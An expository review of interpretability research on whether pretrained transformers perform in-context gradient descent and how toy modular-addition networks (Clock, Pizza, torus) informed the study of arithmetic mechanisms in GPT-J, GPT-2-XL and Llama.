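Dai and colleagues made the stronger claim that in-context learning in pretrained GPT models is a form of implicit fine-tuning. *Learning without training* (2025) still describes implicit gradient descent as a prominent hypothesis. But a proof that a transformer can run gradient descent doesn't show that a transformer trained on text will do so. *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) tested whether pretrained models do.

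Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B up to eight examples of a text-classification task in its prompt, and compared the result with fine-tuning the model on the same examples. The model's ten most likely tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the examples in different orders. Fine-tuning also needed far more data. On the news-classification dataset AG News, it reached 42% accuracy with eight examples and 69% with 512. They describe the 69% result as comparable to prompting with far fewer examples.

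Another test is whether the order of the examples matters. It makes no difference in gradient descent, which averages the error over all examples, but reordering the examples in a prompt changed LLaMA's predictions. Order also affected prompting more than it affected fine-tuning with two common variants of gradient descent, including one that processes examples in small groups. The effect of order rules out an exact equivalence with ordinary gradient descent, but not an approximate version that gives more weight to examples in some positions.

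Shen and colleagues also argue that LLaMA's weight matrices have far too few near-zero entries to match the construction of von Oswald and colleagues, which would require more than 99.99% zeros in some matrices. This is weaker evidence because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, doesn't change what a model does. Such a rotation would replace the zeros with other numbers and leave the gradient step intact.

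The fine-tuning comparison is a fair test of the claim by Dai and colleagues, but a less direct test of the one by von Oswald and colleagues, who propose that the network adjusts a small regression model that exists only in its activations. Shen and colleagues tried to allow for this by fine-tuning only one matrix in one layer. They again found a mismatch, but they could not try every part of the model. They conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

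Later studies have mostly added to the doubts. *IA2* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2025) compared activations in Qwen3 and Llama-3.2 models after prompting and after fine-tuning on the same examples, and found that they differed most in the middle layers. However, it fine-tuned the models until training converged, while an attention layer in the toy account takes only one gradient-descent step. *The Alchemy of Thought* (Narnoli and Surdeanu, 2026) reviews evidence on both sides. It reports that *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (2023) found problems with the measures and baselines used by Dai and colleagues. In support of the toy account, it cites evidence that rare examples influence language models more than common ones, as expected if the models learned from their errors.

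Narnoli and Surdeanu compared three language models with two simple classifiers on six text datasets. One was logistic regression trained on the examples in the prompt, and the other gave the new text the most common label among its nearest neighbours. When the examples were relevant, the language models' answers resembled those of both classifiers, but were slightly closer to nearest neighbours. This result can't settle the question, because a single gradient step starting from zero is itself a vote in which similar examples count for more.

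A sharper test would be to put regression problems in a pretrained model's prompt and change one answer at a time. In the example with y = 2x, raising the answer at x = 2 by 1 should raise the first layer's prediction by 0.6, and doing the same at x = 1 should raise it by 0.3. With multidimensional inputs, the pattern of these effects would also distinguish one gradient step from an exact solution.

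### Why did the searches end differently?

Names, phrases and whole passages often recur in ordinary text, so training a model to predict text strongly favors induction. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* supports this explanation, because the induction heads were weaker when training no longer favored induction. The networks of von Oswald and colleagues trained only on regression problems, and ordinary text rarely contains a list of vectors with answers that depend linearly on them. Addition modulo 113 is also rare in text, but splitting long numbers into tokens turns ordinary sums into modular ones.

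Induction heads are also easy to look for, because researchers can measure the induction score in any transformer without first choosing a layer or head to examine. To look for gradient descent, they have to guess which representation the model fits, which error it reduces and how large its steps are. A mismatch may only mean that they guessed wrong, and many other ways of weighting examples by similarity might also produce a match. Addition is harder to look for than induction heads but easier than gradient descent, because Fourier features are easy to measure but the step that combines two numbers is not. Researchers also found successor heads, which have a simple behavioural test like induction heads, in several model families.

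The toy networks simplified different things. Elhage and colleagues removed the MLPs but kept real tokens and the task of predicting text, and any standard language model with two attention layers has the parts needed for induction. Von Oswald and colleagues changed the task, the inputs and, in their clearest experiments, the attention function. The modulo-113 network used a standard attention layer and MLP but was trained on a narrow task. The gated MLPs in newer models such as Llama provide a way to multiply that this network lacked.

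These cases can't show which condition matters most, because induction heads meet all the conditions and in-context gradient descent meets almost none. Studying a mechanism that has a clear signature but performs a task that hardly ever occurs in text would be more informative, as would studying one that performs a common task but that researchers have found only in a very different architecture.

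## How far did toy results guide these discoveries?

Toy networks have influenced research on pretrained models in three ways. Some researchers took a hypothesis from toy networks, such as the Clock algorithm, and tested it on a large model. Others borrowed a tool, such as Fourier-transforming activations. A third group found a pattern in a large model first, then used toy networks to interpret it. Patterns found this third way are better evidence of a real resemblance, because the researchers weren't looking for a match.

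Papers often present the steps of a project more tidily than they happened, so their accounts of what came first may not be fully reliable. The studies are also not fully independent. Tegmark, for example, co-authored the papers that introduced the Pizza algorithm, the weekday circles and the generalized helix.

### Patterns found before the comparison

Zhou and colleagues investigated whether a model calculates sums or recalls them from training. They plotted how each layer of GPT-2-XL changed the logits and saw regular stripes where a layer favoured every second or every tenth number. They then applied a Fourier transform, which they call a natural way to study such patterns, and noted that the few strong waves match what Nanda and colleagues found in a one-layer network. By this account, the toy result mainly helped with interpretation. It may also have suggested the Fourier transform,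 but the stripes alone would have been enough reason to use one.

Engels and colleagues began with a more general question, whether language models have features with more than one dimension. They mention circles in toy networks in their introduction, but describe research on toy networks and research on large models as mostly "disconnected". Their method grouped the autoencoder's directions without using the names of the days or assuming a circle. They then looked through the plots for shapes they already knew, giving circles as an example. After finding the circles, they chose modular addition as a task that, in the words of their conference slides, "might use these circles".

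Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* warns that this kind of search is prone to a streetlight effect, in which people find things only where it is easy to look. A circle fits in a two-dimensional plot, and the modular-addition work had primed researchers to recognise one, so they could have overlooked less familiar shapes in the same plots. The study's automatic ranking reduces this risk somewhat because it didn't test for circles, but it also examined only two dimensions at a time.

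Nikankin and colleagues drew up their rules by looking at plots of the most influential neurons. This procedure didn't require periodic patterns, yet several of the rules concern remainders. However, the researchers already knew about the Fourier features in GPT-2-XL.

They were also guided by earlier research on language models, which treated each MLP neuron as a memory with a pattern that activates it and a set of tokens that it promotes. In ordinary text, the patterns were topics or short phrases. Someone who thinks of neurons this way will tend to look for one rule per neuron, just as someone who has studied the Clock will tend to look for angles. The two approaches have different biases, so their agreement about remainders is good evidence that the periodic structure is real.

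### Borrowing the Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark relied on toy networks much more to explain GPT-J's computation than to explain its representations. They found the circles and the line by applying a Fourier transform and PCA to GPT-J's activations, aiming for what they call a "ground up" understanding. They write that they took "inspiration" from Nanda and colleagues when they proposed the Clock as the computation.

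In a blog post, Subhash Kantamneni explains the puzzle behind this proposal, which is why a model would add two numbers using circles when it could add their positions on a line. The Clock offers an answer and makes the testable prediction that the helix of a + b should appear at the last token. Researchers found that helix, and it helped them separate the layers that build the sum from those that read it out.

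Some of their tools came from research on other pretrained models. For example, they took the method of patching in a fitted shape from Engels and colleagues. But replacing neurons' inputs with fitted waves is closer to what Nanda and colleagues did in the modulo-113 network.

Kantamneni writes that the similarity to a one-layer transformer gives hope that "our understanding of small models can scale to larger ones". The study supports this for the general plan of the calculation, but it has not yet found the step that combines the two numbers.

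### A prediction that failed

Feucht and colleagues tested a hypothesis from toy networks, that a language model would answer questions about months by adding modulo 12, and rejected it for Llama-3.1-8B.

Their method, distributed alignment search, made this possible because it searches for directions that carry a quantity, whatever the quantity's shape. It identified the same layer for every task, which suggested that the model used ordinary addition throughout. Goodfire wrote in its post about the work that the shared mechanism was a surprise.

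Fourier features were useful again at the next stage. The researchers trained probes for every period from 1 to 150, so they could have found a circle of period 7 or 12 as easily as one of period 10. According to the post, they "wouldn't have discovered this mechanism" without earlier work showing that language models represent numbers with Fourier features. The post cites seven papers for this, but two of them, by Nanda and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues, studied only toy networks. The discovery therefore drew more directly on research on pretrained models than on toy results.

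The post may also overstate how much the discovery depended on Fourier features. The experiment that recovered 14 from "six months after August" didn't use them, and neither did the procedure that picked out the 28 neurons. They were important for explaining what those neurons do, which was the next step.

### What did the guidance cost?

Researchers who start from a hypothesis may test only the structure they expect. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted their helix with combinations of only four periods, 2, 5, 10 and 100. They later applied a Fourier transform to the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons and found that the same four periods were the most common.

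This is a good check on the short periods but a weaker one on the period of 100. The sums run from 0 to 198, so the second-slowest wave in the transform has a period of 99.5, and any smooth trend across the sums would contribute to it. Feucht and colleagues also found periods of 20 and 50 in Llama, which the GPT-J helix does not include.

Most of these studies also used sums in which each number, including the answer, is a single token. These sums resemble those given to toy networks, but the researchers chose them for practical reasons. GPT-2-XL's tokenizer limited which numbers Zhou and colleagues could use, and Kantamneni and Tegmark say they chose single tokens for simplicity. Nikankin and colleagues also used single-token numbers, though they had no hypothesis drawn from toy models.

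Unlike the toy task, single-token sums never wrap around. Longer sums do, because splitting them into three-digit tokens turns them into a series of additions modulo 1000. By avoiding long numbers, researchers left out the setting in which a language model most clearly has to do modular addition.

The name "Clock" also made the toy-model explanation sound more settled than it was. Kantamneni and Tegmark point out that Nanda and colleagues could not isolate the trigonometric step either. For the Pizza, Yip and colleagues note that Zhong and colleagues had run the MLP on every possible input to confirm what it computes, but had not explained how. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later described each first-layer neuron as reading the sum of a wave in a and a wave in b, whereas Nanda and colleagues had modelled the neurons with products of waves.

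A network may use neither Clock nor Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained networks that received the two embeddings side by side rather than added together. The inputs to the neurons formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the angles of a and b separate. The embeddings of numbers on opposite sides of the circle don't cancel on a torus, so a network with this representation need not have the Pizza's weakness.

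They proved that the shape depends on the offsets of the neurons' waves:

- If each neuron has the same offset for a as for b, the inputs form the filled disc found in both Clock and Pizza networks. Two principal components explained more than 99% of the variation in these networks.
- If the two offsets vary independently, the inputs form a torus. Four components then explained about 25% each.

GPT-J could have either shape, because it can store the helices of a and b in different directions. Kantamneni and Tegmark's fits can be used to check which, since they give the positions where each neuron's waves in a and b peak. If the two positions usually match for period 10, the shape is closer to a disc, and if they are unrelated, it is closer to a torus.

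The failed prediction about months did much less harm, because the researchers tested it with a method that could show it was wrong. Apollo Research recommends basing toy models on specific hypotheses about larger models, and studying many kinds of toy model so that researchers don't rely too heavily on one. Researchers studying addition mostly did the opposite, starting with one toy task and then looking for its solution in large models.

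### Toy-network tests for large models

Researchers have developed several measures for identifying a toy network's algorithm or tracking its development. Nobody appears to have published results from applying the four measures in the table to a pretrained language model.

| Measure | What it compares | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | How a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a and in that of b | Near 1 for a Pizza, lower for a Clock |
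| Distance irrelevance | How much the right answer's logit varies among pairs with the same gap, relative to its variation over all pairs | Typically 0 to 0.4 for a Pizza, 0.4 to 1 for a Clock |
| Restricted loss | The network's error when its logits keep only the key frequencies | Low if those frequencies are enough |
| Excluded loss | The error on training examples when the logits lose only the key frequencies | High if the network depends on them rather than on memorised answers |

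Zhong and colleagues treat low distance irrelevance as the most decisive sign of a Pizza. It would also be the easiest of the four signs to measure in a large model, because it requires only the logits. However, a language model's logits also vary with the size of the numbers, which would raise distance irrelevance and could make a Pizza look like a Clock.

Comparing problems with the same answer would reduce this difficulty. For example, 35 + 24 and 32 + 27 both equal 59, and neither involves a carry. The two numbers differ by 11 in the first problem and by 5 in the second, so on a circle of period 10 the Pizza's factor is 0.95 for the first and 0 for the second. If GPT-J used a simple Pizza, its period-10 feature should almost vanish for 32 + 27.

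Researchers could adapt gradient symmetricity to GPT-J by fitting a helix at each number's token and comparing the gradients along matching coordinates, such as the cosine with period 10. If the gradients differed, the model could not be relying only on the average of the two numbers' points on the helix.

These two measures may be less informative than they first seemed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues re-examined the original networks and found that neurons in both the Clock and the Pizza responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a dependence that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza from the Clock.

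Nanda and colleagues designed restricted and excluded loss to track how a network develops during training. The closest equivalent in a pretrained model is the filtering experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which removed all the waves on one side of a cutoff. A restricted-loss test would instead keep a few strong waves, such as those with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 and some longer ones, and remove the rest. Running this test over the whole dataset would show whether a few waves are enough in general, as they are for 15 + 93.

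Similar tests are still used on small networks. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* trained models on modular arithmetic written in artificial languages. It reduced their MLP activations to the average and five Fourier components, and found that these components were sufficient and necessary for the models' performance.

Even a small change to the task can make restricted loss harder to interpret. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024), restricting networks to their key frequencies preserved performance on modular addition. On modular subtraction, the same restriction raised the loss from about 0.0000001 to 0.71, because the network also depended on frequencies that the usual threshold had missed. A poor result in a language model could likewise mean that the researchers left out a period the model uses.

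Excluded loss could show when a language model starts to depend on periodic features. Researchers could remove periods 2, 5 and 10 from the representation of the sum at successive training checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and measure how much performance drops. To distinguish calculation from memorization, as the original measure does, they would also need to know which sums had already appeared in the model's training text.
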